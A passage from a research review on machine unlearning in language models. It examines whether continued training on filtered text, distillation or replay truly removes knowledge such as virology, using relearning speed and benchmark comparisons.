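*Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (He, Sarwar and colleagues, 2025) studied small language models that label text instead of writing it. The models had to mark words that name, for example, a person, a disease or a chemical. After training them on the full data, He and colleagues removed 1% or 10% of the sentences and continued training on the rest for many epochs. Continued training was the slowest method they compared. The table gives the scores out of 100 after removal of 1%.

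| Dataset | Forget set after retain-only training | Forget set, reference | New sentences, reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNUT16, social media | 99.14 | 54.55 | 50.28 |
| WNUT17, social media | 91.67 | 54.54 | 53.57 |
| NCBI-Disease, biomedicine | 95.47 | 87.84 | 86.54 |
| ChEMU, chemistry | 98.95 | 95.83 | 95.53 |

The continued models scored at least 99 on the retain set in every case, and on two of the datasets they labelled the forgotten sentences almost as well. The reference treated those sentences much like new ones, as it should, but it still got nearly everything right on the chemistry data because the other sentences had taught it the task. The continued model's 98.95 on the forgotten chemistry sentences is therefore only 3 points from the reference, even though it looks like a complete failure to forget, whereas nearly the same score on WNUT16 is 45 points from the reference.

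The baseline comes from research on image classifiers. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019) describes experiments with photographs and celebrity faces, in which a network had to forget either 100 images from one class or the whole class. Further training on the remaining images used a slightly raised learning rate to encourage forgetting. In three of the four experiments, the network still classified every forgotten image correctly. In the fourth, where it had to forget a whole class of photographs, it misclassified 10% of them, while the reference misclassified all of them. In the 100-image experiments, the reference misclassified only 15% of the faces and 19% of the photographs, because it could recognise most of them from other images of the same class.

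A forget score close to the reference's can also be a coincidence. In *Challenging Forgets* (2024), an image classifier given retain-only training misclassified 5.46% of randomly chosen forgotten images, and the reference misclassified 5.76%. But the continued classifier also misclassified 2.9% of the retained images, where the reference made no errors, and 9.7% of new images, compared with 6% for the reference. It had become worse at the whole task, which happened to bring its error on the forgotten images close to the reference's.

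### Why the retain set alone changes so little

In linear regression with more weights than examples, as mentioned earlier, further training on the retain set doesn't change a model that already fits all its data. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* compares this with training from scratch. Both lead to weights w that fit the retain set perfectly, but not to the same ones:

further training: the w closest to the original weights that fits the retain set

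training from scratch: the w closest to zero that fits the retain set

Further training on the retained data therefore leaves the model unchanged, and the loss on the forget set stays at zero. Training from scratch on the retained data does not push the model to store anything that only the forget set requires.

In this model, forgetting does not increase when the two sets have features in common. Training on one set then touches weights that the other uses, but those weights already have values that suit both. The same paper tested the baseline on a real network that had to forget one of ten classes of photographs. The network misclassified only 8.36% of the images it was meant to forget, instead of 100%, although the extra training took about 3% of the time needed for the reference.

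The argument depends on the original model fitting its data perfectly and on the retain set agreeing with the forget set. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) designed a test in which the two sets disagree. They swap the labels on some images from two classes, say cats and dogs, so a network trained on all the data learns to confuse the two. The mislabelled images form the forget set, and the retain set still contains correctly labelled cats and dogs. Further training on the retain set can therefore correct the confusion.

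Misinformation normally conflicts with the rest of a corpus in a way that text about virology doesn't. For example, the forget set might contain the false claim that birds carry hantaviruses, while the retain set contains the correct statement that rodents do. Continued training on the retain set would then train the model directly against the false claim.

Goel and colleagues also proposed two baselines that take less compute and change only the last few layers of a network. One continues training those layers on the retain set. The other resets them to random weights and retrains them. Both did better than several more elaborate methods, but changing only the final layer removed just a small part of what the network had learned from the forget set, because traces remain in the earlier layers. In *Challenging Forgets*, resetting the last layers left an error of 3.08% on the forgotten images,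 which was further from the reference's 5.76% than the error after ordinary retain-only training.

These experiments give only weak support for the common suggestion that more epochs, a higher learning rate or a smaller model would make the baseline forget more. He et al. used small models and many epochs but found almost no forgetting on WNUT16. In FAME, the smaller model forgot less than the larger one. Raising the learning rate in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* had a visible effect in one of four experiments. Training aggressive enough to produce a large drop may also damage retained knowledge, as the scientific abstracts suggest.

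### Facts that appear in both sets

A filter that removes one document may keep others that contain the same facts. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to study this. They invented 120 professors and described them in five documents, each in a different style, such as an interview or a list. All five documents cover the same 60 professors, and each also covers 12 professors who appear nowhere else. The first document is the forget set.

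Both models are Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The original was trained on all five documents, and the reference only on the four retained ones. Scores are out of 100.

| Questions about | Original | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Professors only in the forgotten document | 83.8 | 5.2 |
| Professors in all five documents | 98.6 | 98.3 |
| Professors only in a retained document | 88.7 | 84.8 |

Removing the document before training eliminated almost all of the model's knowledge of the 12 professors who appeared only there, but had almost no effect on its knowledge of the 60 shared professors, who also appeared in the retained text. Filtering can therefore remove only knowledge of facts that the retained text neither states nor implies. Tests of filtered continuation should concentrate on such facts. For the shared professors, the gap between models trained with and without the document is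 only 0.3 points, so a random drop of one point would give a gap closure above 3.

Jeung and colleagues tried nine configurations of unlearning methods, all of which used the forgotten document directly. None came close to the reference. Scores fell to between 24.3 and 55.1 for the 12 professors and to between 33.5 and 74.0 for the shared professors. The version of MUSE based on novels poses a similar difficulty, since its retain set concerns the same fictional world as the forgotten books. *GROM* (2026) reports that two methods that removed all measured memory of the books also reduced scores on questions about the retained material to 0.00 and 0.13.

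Retain-only training should have the opposite weakness. Every pass over the other four documents repeats the shared facts, so the model should keep them. But nothing in those documents contradicts what it has learned about the 12 missing professors, so it would probably keep most of that too.

### How far the comparison with pretraining goes

Strictly, the reference for a language model should be a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *FIT to Forget* that benchmarks don't do this because outsiders lack the original pretraining corpus, and even with it a new run would be too expensive. Instead, they generate artificial forget and retain sets, then train one copy of a pretrained model on both and a second copy, the reference, only on the retain set. Savelli and colleagues and Jeung and colleagues built their references the same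 way.

A reference model trained only on retained data works well for invented people, because the pretraining data contains nothing about them. It would not work for virology, because both copies of the pretrained model would start with whatever virology it had learned, so the reference could not show how a model without that knowledge performs. Only a model trained from scratch on filtered data avoids this problem.

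Models also learn the invented facts differently from pretraining knowledge. A benchmark typically states each fact in one or a few wordings and repeats it for several epochs. In pretraining, a model learns that rodents carry hantaviruses from many documents that word the fact differently and connect it with other facts. Knowledge learned this way may be harder to erase, in which case the benchmarks overstate how much a model would forget through continued training on filtered text.

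The training itself differs in ways that could have the opposite effect. The model has already seen a benchmark's retain set several times, so it makes few errors there and its weights change little. Continued training on web text uses mostly documents the model has never seen, so its errors keep changing the weights. It also lasts far longer. TOFU's retain set has 3,600 question-answer pairs of about 60 tokens each, or about 216,000 tokens per epoch, and one billion tokens is more than 4,600 times as much. Slow drift could matter at that length even though it barely shows in the benchmarks.

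Some unlearning benchmarks do target real knowledge from pretraining, including WMDP, the source of O'Brien and colleagues' virology questions, and RWKU, which asks about famous people. Neither comes with a retain set taken from the model's own pretraining data, so researchers substitute other text. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) uses a collection of Wikipedia articles for WMDP and passages about other celebrities for RWKU. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses text about ten other people when the model should forget ten celebrities. These substitutes help preserve general abilities while another part of the method tries to remove the target knowledge. Training on them alone would be a poor test of filtered continuation, because it would mix the effect of omitting the topic with the effect of switching to much narrower text.

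## Relearning speed as a test of whether knowledge is gone

Unlearning benchmarks mostly score a model's output, which can't show whether the model has lost a fact or only stopped producing it. How quickly the model relearns the fact can distinguish the two cases.

Relearning savings measure how much less training a model needs the second time, as a share of what a beginner needs:

savings = (steps for a first learner − steps for a relearner) / steps for a first learner

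Suppose a filtered-from-scratch model needs 1,000 training steps on virology papers before it can answer 40% of a set of questions. A second model learned virology in pretraining, but after filtered continuation it scores as badly as the first did before those steps. If the second model needs only 250 steps to reach 40%, the savings are (1,000 − 250) / 1,000 = 0.75, so the continuation suppressed much of the knowledge without erasing it. If it also needs 1,000 steps, the savings are 0 and the knowledge counts as erased. Savings are negative if the second model is slower than the first, for instance because it must first unlearn a wrong answer.

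A relearner that starts with a slightly higher score reaches the target sooner even if it learns no faster. Researchers can account for this head start by comparing how much each model improves over the same number of steps. But that comparison is unreliable if the relearner still knows nearly everything, because it has little room to improve.

### From nonsense syllables to neural networks

Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced savings in 1885 as a measure of how much faster something is learned the second time. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later timed himself relearning them. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) traces the measure from Ebbinghaus to neural networks and notes that savings can reveal memories that tests of recall and recognition miss. In 1989, Hetherington and Seidenberg used savings to qualify the claim that networks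 suffer "catastrophic interference", a drastic loss of old associations when they learn new ones. A network that fails a test on the old associations may still relearn them quickly.

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a network on a set of associations and then on new ones, which made it worse at the old set. When they retrained it on only some of the old associations, it also got better at the others. They proposed giving each connection an extra, temporary weight that could cancel the interference.

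*Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) explains that this recovery happens because a network spreads each association over all its weights. Forgetting shifts those weights, and relearning some associations reverses part of the shift, which helps the network recover the rest.

Retraining a network on one item can partly restore its answer to another. Suppose a network has two weights, and its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. Item A has the inputs (1, 0) and the answer 1, and item B has the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and the answer −0.2. The weights (1, −1) give both answers. If later training shifts the weights to (1.5, −0.5), the output for B becomes 0.5, an error of 0.7. Retraining on A alone returns the first weight to 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The output for B is then 0.2, which reduces the error to 0.4.

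Recovery happens only on average. If the weights had shifted to (1.5, −1.5) instead, practice on A would have increased the error on B from 0.1 to 0.4. Over the two cases, the mean squared error on B still falls from 0.25 to 0.16. In a network that starts at (0, 0) and has never learned either item, practice on A moves the weights to (1, 0) and raises the error on B from 0.2 to 0.8.

A stricter test for virology would compare a model that had continued training on filtered text with one trained from scratch on filtered text. Both would be trained on the same half of a set of unrelated facts and tested on the other half. If the first model improves more on the untaught facts, it has probably recovered something it stored.

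How often a network has been trained on something also affects how quickly it relearns it. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) trained an image network on ten tasks one after another, each a yes-or-no question such as whether a picture contains a red object. Whenever they added a task, they also retrained the network on the earlier ones until it answered 95% of new examples correctly. The retraining an old task needed fell roughly as a power of the number of times the network had been trained on it. When they trained the network on a new task alone, it also forgot the most heavily trained tasks more slowly. A base model is trained on virology throughout pretraining, so its knowledge of the subject may well be more durable than facts a researcher taught it shortly before a test.

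### Invented facts with three histories

Zhou measured savings for single facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters. The 576 facts describe an invented world, where the element of the entity Myrorak is zoridium, for example. They cover 6 relations such as "element", each with 8 possible answers and 12 entities per answer. Zhou rejected any candidate fact for which the model already ranked the intended answer first. Zhou chose the settings using 384 of the facts and took the final results from the other 192.

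Each fact's training history varied between copies of the model. Each of the three histories contains ten training statements, and for Myrorak they differ as follows.

| History | What the model trained on |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium; Myrorak's registry code |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code; the element of another entity, Dalooq, is zoridium |
| Wrong | Myrorak's element is queltrium; Myrorak's registry code |

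In the control history, the training text mentioned both Myrorak and zoridium but never linked them. In the wrong history, the model was trained to give a false answer to the question about Myrorak's element.

Zhou then trained every copy on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without repeating the old ones. To follow the old facts, Zhou used the log-odds of the correct answer,

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

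where p is the probability of the correct answer relative to the eight possible ones. The advantage of the learned history over the control was smallest between steps 75 and 125, at 0.38 to 0.43. Even then, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for learned facts. By step 250 the advantage was back at 1.1 to 1.5, although none of the facts had reappeared, much like the temporary collapse that Palit and colleagues observed. Zhou had first checked only a few points along the stream and missed the low point completely.

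The main test started from step 100. For each fact and history, Zhou trained a separate copy of the model on two sentences that state the fact, then tested that copy with differently worded prompts. The gain in the table is the extra rise in log-odds during relearning, averaged over measurements after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. The last column gives the updates saved as a share of those needed to teach the model a new fact.

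| Comparison | Extra gain in log-odds | Updates saved |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and control, main experiment | 0.177 | 18% |
| Learned and control, repeated with three histories | 0.170 | 19% |
| Learned and wrong | 0.171 | 24% |
| Wrong and control | −0.002 | −5% |

The model relearned facts faster if it had learned them before. Practice with the question does not seem to explain this, because earlier training on a false answer gave no advantage over the control. Practice may still have helped a little, since the false answer could have slowed relearning by a similar amount.

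The 18% figure is less reliable than the gain in log-odds. Previously learned facts needed about 0.69 fewer updates than control facts to bring the correct answer to a probability of 0.9. Zhou divided this by the 3.7 to 4.0 updates that the model typically needed for 192 other facts it had never encountered. These numbers rely on interpolation, because Zhou took readings after two and four updates but not in between, and they include the learned facts' head start. The gain of 0.177 excludes each history's starting level, and it stayed positive in all three runs after Zhou adjusted for the remaining difference between starting levels.

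From step 50 to step 250, the extra gain stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21, while the advantage in output varied roughly threefold. The drop in a fact's log-odds was therefore a poor predictor of how much easier the fact was to relearn. Before the stream began, the extra gain was −4.89 because the model already knew the learned facts and could hardly improve on them.

Zhou wanted to compare the histories at a point where their outputs were the same, but none of the ordinary training runs reached one. A harsher recipe, which combined wrong answers with a higher learning rate, reduced the advantage in output to about 0.09. But it also drove both histories down to chance and raised the model's perplexity on the stream to about 1,900, which means the model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 1,900 equally likely ones. The histories matched only because the model no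 longer worked, so Zhou excluded the recipe. The 18% therefore applies only to facts that the model had partly forgotten, not to facts that had vanished from its output.

The standard for equal outputs was also too strict. Zhou planned to count outputs as equal if the average distance between the answer probabilities of models with different training histories was below 0.03 (0 means identical). But models with the same history and different random seeds were at least 0.040 apart. To show that a continued model behaves like one trained from scratch on filtered data, researchers should first measure how far apart two such from-scratch models are, although that requires another full training run.

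These results come from one small model and three random seeds. Zhou also taught the facts shortly before the test, in a few fixed phrasings. A new fact took only about four updates to teach, so earlier learning couldn't save many updates. The experiment gives good evidence that a partly forgotten fact can leave something useful in the weights, but we can't use the 18% figure to predict the savings for virology after filtered continuation.

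### Matching a model that never learned

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that has learned a topic keeps any knowledge of it after being made to give the same outputs as a model that never learned it. The researchers trained a model with about 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and wanted to remove the Korean. They trained a second model with the same architecture on only the English, so it never saw Korean.

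They then continued training the bilingual model so that its outputs matched those of the never-exposed model. This is distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the probabilities that another model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next token. The loss for each position in the text is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

loss = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero if the student assigns exactly the same probabilities as the teacher. Lee and colleagues used both English and Korean text for this, so the bilingual model had to reproduce the teacher's poor predictions for Korean as well as its good predictions for English. The loss fell close to zero.

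For comparison, they trained a student with random starting weights to match the same teacher on the same kind of text. This gave them three models with almost the same outputs: the teacher never exposed to Korean, the student that started from random weights, and the student that had previously learned Korean.

Lee and colleagues trained all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean. They repeated this at ten learning rates and recorded the best result at each point in training, because an unsuitable rate could make stored knowledge look lost. The student that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the other two at every learning rate. The student with random starting weights learned at nearly the same speed as the teacher. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with about 300 million parameters that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition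 and subtraction.

The knowledge therefore remained despite near-perfect agreement in outputs, and a gap closure of 1 would not show erasure either. Training to match the teacher on Korean text also targeted the knowledge far more directly than filtered continuation does, since filtered continuation never trains on the target topic. If that training left much of the Korean in the weights, a similarly long run that only leaves Korean out of the data should leave at least as much.

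However, half of the original training text was Korean, whereas even the strict virology filter that O'Brien and colleagues used removed less than a tenth of the documents. The models were also tiny by current standards. The comparison shows that models with the same outputs can retain different amounts of knowledge, but it doesn't show how much knowledge of a rare topic would survive in a larger model.

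### Starting again from damaged weights

The result with the randomly initialized student suggested a way to make unlearning last. Developers rarely have a model that was never exposed to the knowledge for the student to imitate, because making one is the expense they want to avoid. Lee and colleagues instead took a model that had the knowledge and applied ordinary unlearning, which suppressed the knowledge but left it easy to recover. They then distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialized student.

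Of the three unlearning methods tested, MaxEnt was the most successful overall. It trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on Korean text while keeping its normal predictions on English. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to about 12.4, roughly the loss of a model that treats every token in its vocabulary as equally likely. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Without distillation, the model soon relearned Korean. A student model trained on its outputs relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered text.

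The student learns only what affects the teacher's outputs on the distillation text. The suppressed model's Korean no longer affected those outputs, so hardly any of it passed to the student. The result depends on how well the teacher's knowledge is suppressed before distillation. With RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on the target text, the arithmetic model still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly, and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems. With MaxEnt, the figures were 1.3% and 80%. After distillation, the RMU student relearned faster than the other students, though still more slowly than the RMU model itself.

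Distilling into random weights means training a whole model again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model's weights instead of replacing them:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

In Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO, setting α = 0 leaves the weights unchanged, and setting α = β = 1 replaces them entirely with noise at the scale of an ordinary random initialization. Distillation then trains the student until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

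A larger α made relearning slower and the repair longer. For Korean, even α = 0.2 made a noticeable difference, while for arithmetic the improvement was meaningful only from about α = 0.55. How far the old weights shrank mattered more than the amount of noise, and shrinking them without adding noise could also work.

"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" scored each student on a scale from 0, for a model that had only gone through unlearning, to 1, for one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered text. The scale resembles gap closure but uses performance after relearning, so it accounts for stored knowledge. At its strongest setting, UNDO reached about 1 with 60 to 80% of the compute needed to train from scratch. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it.

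Lee and colleagues compared the number of training steps, which overstates the saving in compute because each step also involves running a teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, an ordinary step takes six operations per parameter per token, and running a teacher of the same size adds two. If the steps are otherwise alike, 60 to 80% of the steps would take about 80 to 107% of the operations. Even without counting the teacher, a run like those of O'Brien and colleagues would need roughly 9,400 to 12,500 H100 hours, compared with 142 for a five-billion-token continuation.

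Lee and colleagues also tried using a version that needed much less compute to remove knowledge about biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They used α = 0.25 without noise and distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. The models relearned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but their average score on MMLU, a general exam, was 4.88% lower. Other methods achieved a similar balance between relearning speed and MMLU score. Lee and colleagues suspect that the distillation was too short.

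These results suggest why a short filtered continuation is unlikely to erase much. UNDO works because it first destroys much of what the weights hold, and restoring the useful part then takes further compute. A continuation takes little compute because it starts from weights that already work, but those weights still contain the unwanted knowledge. In principle, a developer could damage the weights and repair them with filtered text instead of a teacher's outputs. That would be an unusual form of filtered continuation, and it would probably need a long run too.

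### Virology after training on Wikipedia

O'Brien and colleagues ran an experiment closer to filtered continuation, with models of realistic size. To test whether safeguards survive harmless further training, as when a company adapts an open model to its own documents, they trained several of their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used the same settings as when training on the virology papers and tracked the models' scores on the virology questions.

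When trained on WikiText, models protected by Circuit Breaking quickly regained their virology scores, while the scores of the filtered models did not change. The filtered models serve as a control, because their scores should also have risen if WikiText had taught the answers or made models better at exam questions. The circuit-broken models must therefore have recovered knowledge that the safeguard had suppressed but not removed from their weights.

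The recovery also shows that continued training on Wikipedia text did not quickly erase the unfiltered model's knowledge of virology. According to *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for that model, O'Brien and colleagues applied Circuit Breaking to each model's final checkpoint. The circuit-broken version of that model therefore started with all the virology it had learned in pretraining, and this knowledge survived both Circuit Breaking and the Wikipedia training that undid Circuit Breaking.

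This argument covers only the early part of the runs, since the scores returned quickly. A more direct test would follow the unfiltered model without any safeguard, which O'Brien and colleagues included in their plot of this experiment. Its curve shows the effect of continued training on text with little virology, which is nearly the same as continued training on filtered text. However, they discuss only the filtered and circuit-broken models, because they wanted to know whether safeguards last. If the unfiltered model's curve stays near its starting point, the training left the knowledge intact, but if it falls towards the filtered models' scores, the training suppressed or erased some of that knowledge.

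Even a flat curve would support only a limited conclusion. The runs extend to about 12,000 steps, which at the stated batch size is at most 390 million tokens, or 0.07% of the model's pretraining tokens. Half of O'Brien and colleagues' runs on the virology papers trained only small matrices added to the model, and the WikiText runs used the same settings. Wikipedia is also much narrower than a filtered pretraining corpus, and nobody had removed virology from it. Still, anyone can download the unfiltered model and repeat the run with text from which the filter has removed the topic.

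### Stored facts or related skills

A model may relearn facts quickly because it has kept related skills that make them easier to learn, even if it has lost the facts themselves. A model that knows a lot about bacteria, laboratory methods and the style of scientific papers could learn virology quickly without having stored anything about hantaviruses. Davidson and Mozer found such an effect in their image network. From the third task onwards, it learned each new task faster than the one before. Compared with an untrained network, it would appear to show savings on tasks it had never learned.

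A model learning the material for the first time therefore needs the same related skills as the model relearning it. Zhou's control history meets this requirement for single facts, because the model had seen the same names and answers in the same kinds of sentences. For virology, a model trained from scratch on filtered data meets it after the same continued training on retained text, because it has learned the bacteriology and scientific style that the filter left in.

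In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the student with random starting weights had also read Korean during distillation, but it learned Korean as slowly as the never-exposed teacher. Reading the text while imitating a teacher that couldn't predict it gave no advantage comparable to that of the student that had once known Korean. This answers another version of the objection, that the once-capable student learned fast only because Korean text was familiar to it. That student could have kept vocabulary, grammar or more general features of Korean, and the loss on Korean text doesn't separate these. Zhou's experiment is more informative about individual facts, while Lee and colleagues' shows a larger effect for a whole ability.

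A rise in multiple-choice scores alone is poor evidence of recovered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also adjusted their models' internal activity directly, using 32 questions to find an adjustment that made correct answers more likely in general. This was surprisingly effective on multiple choice, even in the filtered models, but not on the cloze version. They suspect that the adjustment brought out general tricks for choosing among four options. Loss on whole articles can also mislead. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, the filtered models caught up on articles but remained far behind on answers.

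Testing the model on facts that are absent from the relearning text is a stronger control, provided that it can't infer them from that text. For example, a paper about one virus may contain enough information about its family to answer a question about another. To measure how much improvement comes from such inference, researchers can train a second model on the same papers, one whose pretraining data was filtered from the start. If the model that had only continued training on filtered text improves more, the difference is better evidence that it still stored the facts.

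Slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is gone, either. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with the extra training steps needed about 20 times as much medical text as one that was only filtered, which makes its savings (1 − 20) / 1 = −19. It couldn't have held less of this knowledge than a model that never learned the material, so the steps must have made its weights harder to train on medical text. A model given continued training on filtered text could in principle relearn slowly for the same reason and still hold some of the facts. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on what a model can be made to do, because a better method might recover more.

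Relearning tests would add little computation to a controlled comparison. O'Brien and colleagues report that each run on the virology papers took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Testing four models (the filtered continuation, its unfiltered control, the original model and the model trained from scratch on filtered data) would therefore take roughly 136 chip-hours, less than 1% of the chip-hours for one of their pretraining runs.

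## Learning rate, replay and length of the continued training

Whether continued training on filtered text erases anything may depend on the learning rate, how much old text the developer mixes in and when training stops. Researchers have nearly always studied these choices to prevent forgetting, but their results can also show which settings cause it.

A developer wants the model to lose one topic and keep the rest, so a large amount of forgetting is not a success in itself. A better measure of a recipe is its selectivity:

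selectivity = rise in target loss − rise in general loss

General loss is the loss on the kinds of text the filter keeps. A recipe that raises the virology loss by 0.30 and the general loss by 0.28 has a selectivity of 0.02. A recipe that raises the virology loss by 0.05 without changing the general loss has a selectivity of 0.05, so it is better even though the model forgets less virology.

### Raising and lowering the learning rate

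By the end of pretraining, the learning rate has usually fallen to a tenth of its peak or less. In continued training, a developer can keep it there or raise it again (rewarming). Gupta and colleagues studied rewarming in a 2023 workshop paper, which Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues expanded into a much larger study, *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). They trained a model with 405 million parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed English corpus, with a learning rate that peaked at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and fell to 3 × 10⁻⁵. They then trained the model on a second corpus with a new learning rate schedule.

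The new schedule has two phases. During the warm-up, which lasts T steps, the rate rises in a straight line:

rate at step t = peak × t / T

It then falls along half a cosine wave:

rate = minimum + (peak − minimum) / 2 × (1 + cos(π × share of the decay completed))

Halfway through the decay, the rate is midway between the peak and the minimum.

Rewarming makes the model temporarily worse at predicting text of every kind. With large steps, the weights keep overshooting the values that would give the lowest loss, and they settle only when the steps shrink again. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, held the learning rate constant, usually above its level at the end of pretraining. Their fitted formula includes a rise of 0.05 to 0.06 in the loss on pretraining text for each of the twelve datasets they trained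 on. They expect some rise even if the model trains only on more pretraining text, because the higher rate cancels part of the benefit of the earlier decay. Someone who tests a model's knowledge of virology during continued training could mistake this general rise for forgetting, so the test should wait until the rate has come down.

The length of the warm-up made little difference. Ibrahim and colleagues tried warm-ups of 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the planned steps. Without any warm-up the loss spiked at first, but after 50 billion tokens all the models had forgotten about the same amount and learned about the same amount. Their standard warm-up of 1% took about three billion tokens on the larger corpus. A continuation of one billion tokens would end a third of the way through that warm-up, so it needs a much shorter one.

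The peak rate mattered more. The model forgot least about the Pile with a constant rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Among the runs that rewarmed and then decayed the rate, higher peaks (1.5, 3 and 6 × 10⁻⁴) led to more forgetting and better learning of the new corpus, though the differences were small. These results concern the Pile as a whole, so they don't show whether a high rate would make a model forget virology faster than everything else.

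In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) recommend a gentler schedule. They continued training a 15-billion-parameter Nvidia model, already trained on 8 trillion tokens, to improve its general abilities. Their best schedule started at pretraining's final learning rate, 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, and fell to a hundredth of that. Adding a warm-up or changing the peak lowered accuracy.

One of their comparisons resembles filtered continuation. Continued training for 300 billion tokens on the original mixture raised average accuracy on four tests from 48.9% to 51.5%. Continued training without the web crawl, which had supplied most of the original text, raised it to 52.9%, so leaving out most of the corpus at this late stage did no visible harm. The tests covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, which the remaining sources also cover, so the model might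 still have forgotten subjects found only in web pages. But the result gives no evidence that continued training at a low learning rate removes knowledge of the material it leaves out.

### How much replay protects

The standard protection against forgetting is to mix text from the original training data into later training, which is called replay. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the share of replayed text while holding the number of tokens constant. They continued training on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English corpus, or on 200 billion tokens of German. The table gives the loss on the Pile, which was 2.17 before the continued training. Gap closure is 1 for a model trained from scratch on the new corpus alone.

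| Share of replay | Pile loss after SlimPajama | Gap closure | Pile loss after German | Gap closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 0.79 | 3.56 | 0.77 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 0.26 | 2.83 | 0.37 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 0.18 | 2.57 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 0.12 | 2.46 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | −0.03 | 2.24 | 0.04 |
| New corpus from scratch | 2.51 | 1 | 3.97 | 1 |

Without replay, both models moved more than three-quarters of the way to a model that had never trained on the Pile. The true figures may be higher, because the continued models had seen more text in total than the reference models, and a reference model trained for longer would probably predict the Pile somewhat better.

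Forgetting this much took about as many tokens as a new run, so continued training saved no tokens. The forgetting was also unselective, most obviously in the German case, where English virology became harder to predict but presumably so did unrelated English text, such as recipes. Average accuracy on English tests fell from 34.0% to 29.2%, and replaying 25% of the old text brought it back to 32.5%.

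Even very small shares of replay greatly reduced forgetting. With 1% replay, the model forgot a third as much after SlimPajama and about half as much after German. In a model with 10 billion parameters, loss on the Pile rose by 0.23 without replay and by 0.04 with 5% replay. *Domain adapted machine translation* (2024) reports that less than a tenth of the usual amount of generic text gave about 80% of the protection against forgetting.

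Bethune and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss on pretraining text after training on a smaller dataset:

loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

Here D is the number of different tokens in the dataset, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of replay. The other letters are constants fitted for each dataset. For a mathematics dataset very unlike web text, α = 0.74, β = 0.44, A = 389, B = 9,135 and E = 0.06. With 30 million tokens of this data, the formula gives the following rises in loss.

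| Parameters | Without replay | With 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 1.82 | 0.12 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.20 | 0.06 |

With replay, the constant E accounts for about half of the remaining rise in the small model and nearly all of it in the large one. For OpenWebText2, a dataset of ordinary web pages, the rise in the large model is only 0.09 even without replay, and E accounts for 0.05 of that. A filtered web corpus is even closer to the model's earlier training data. If the formula holds for such a corpus, the loss on general text would change mainly because of the learning rate and hardly at all because of the missing documents.

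The formula also predicts less forgetting in larger models. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, found instead that switching to a new corpus raised the loss on the original data by nearly the same amount in models with 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The two groups trained very differently. Bethune and colleagues repeated small datasets until the model began to overfit, and memorising that data may cause more forgetting in a small model.

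### The dilemma of filtered replay

These results suggest that a developer could make a model forget virology by training it on very different text, such as German, while replaying English text without virology to preserve its other knowledge.

Replay also helps a model retain what it learned from text that isn't replayed. In Ibrahim and colleagues' runs, replaying 1% of the old corpus preserved much of the model's ability to predict the other 99%. Filtered replay would preserve general ability, but that includes the English grammar, scientific vocabulary, general biology and habit of answering questions that the model needs to use what it knows about viruses. Without replay, general ability declines along with knowledge of the topic.

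Even text unrelated to the old facts can help a model retain them. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) studies models that memorise one set of facts and then train on other data. Its method, REMIX, mixes random or generic text into the training, which reduces how much the model forgets of the first set. Similarly, Palit and colleagues found that replaying an eighth of the old facts protected many of the others.

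Filtered continuation on web text is the extreme form of filtered replay, because nearly everything the model trains on resembles its old training data. Mixing German with filtered English might make the model forget more. To tell whether that forgetting was selective, a developer would have to check whether the loss on virology stayed high when the loss on other English text fell.

Wang, Tissue and colleagues found a pattern that makes such a separation look difficult. They measured the loss on text that belonged to neither the old nor the new corpus, including scientific papers, books and programming questions. A fixed blend predicted it well:

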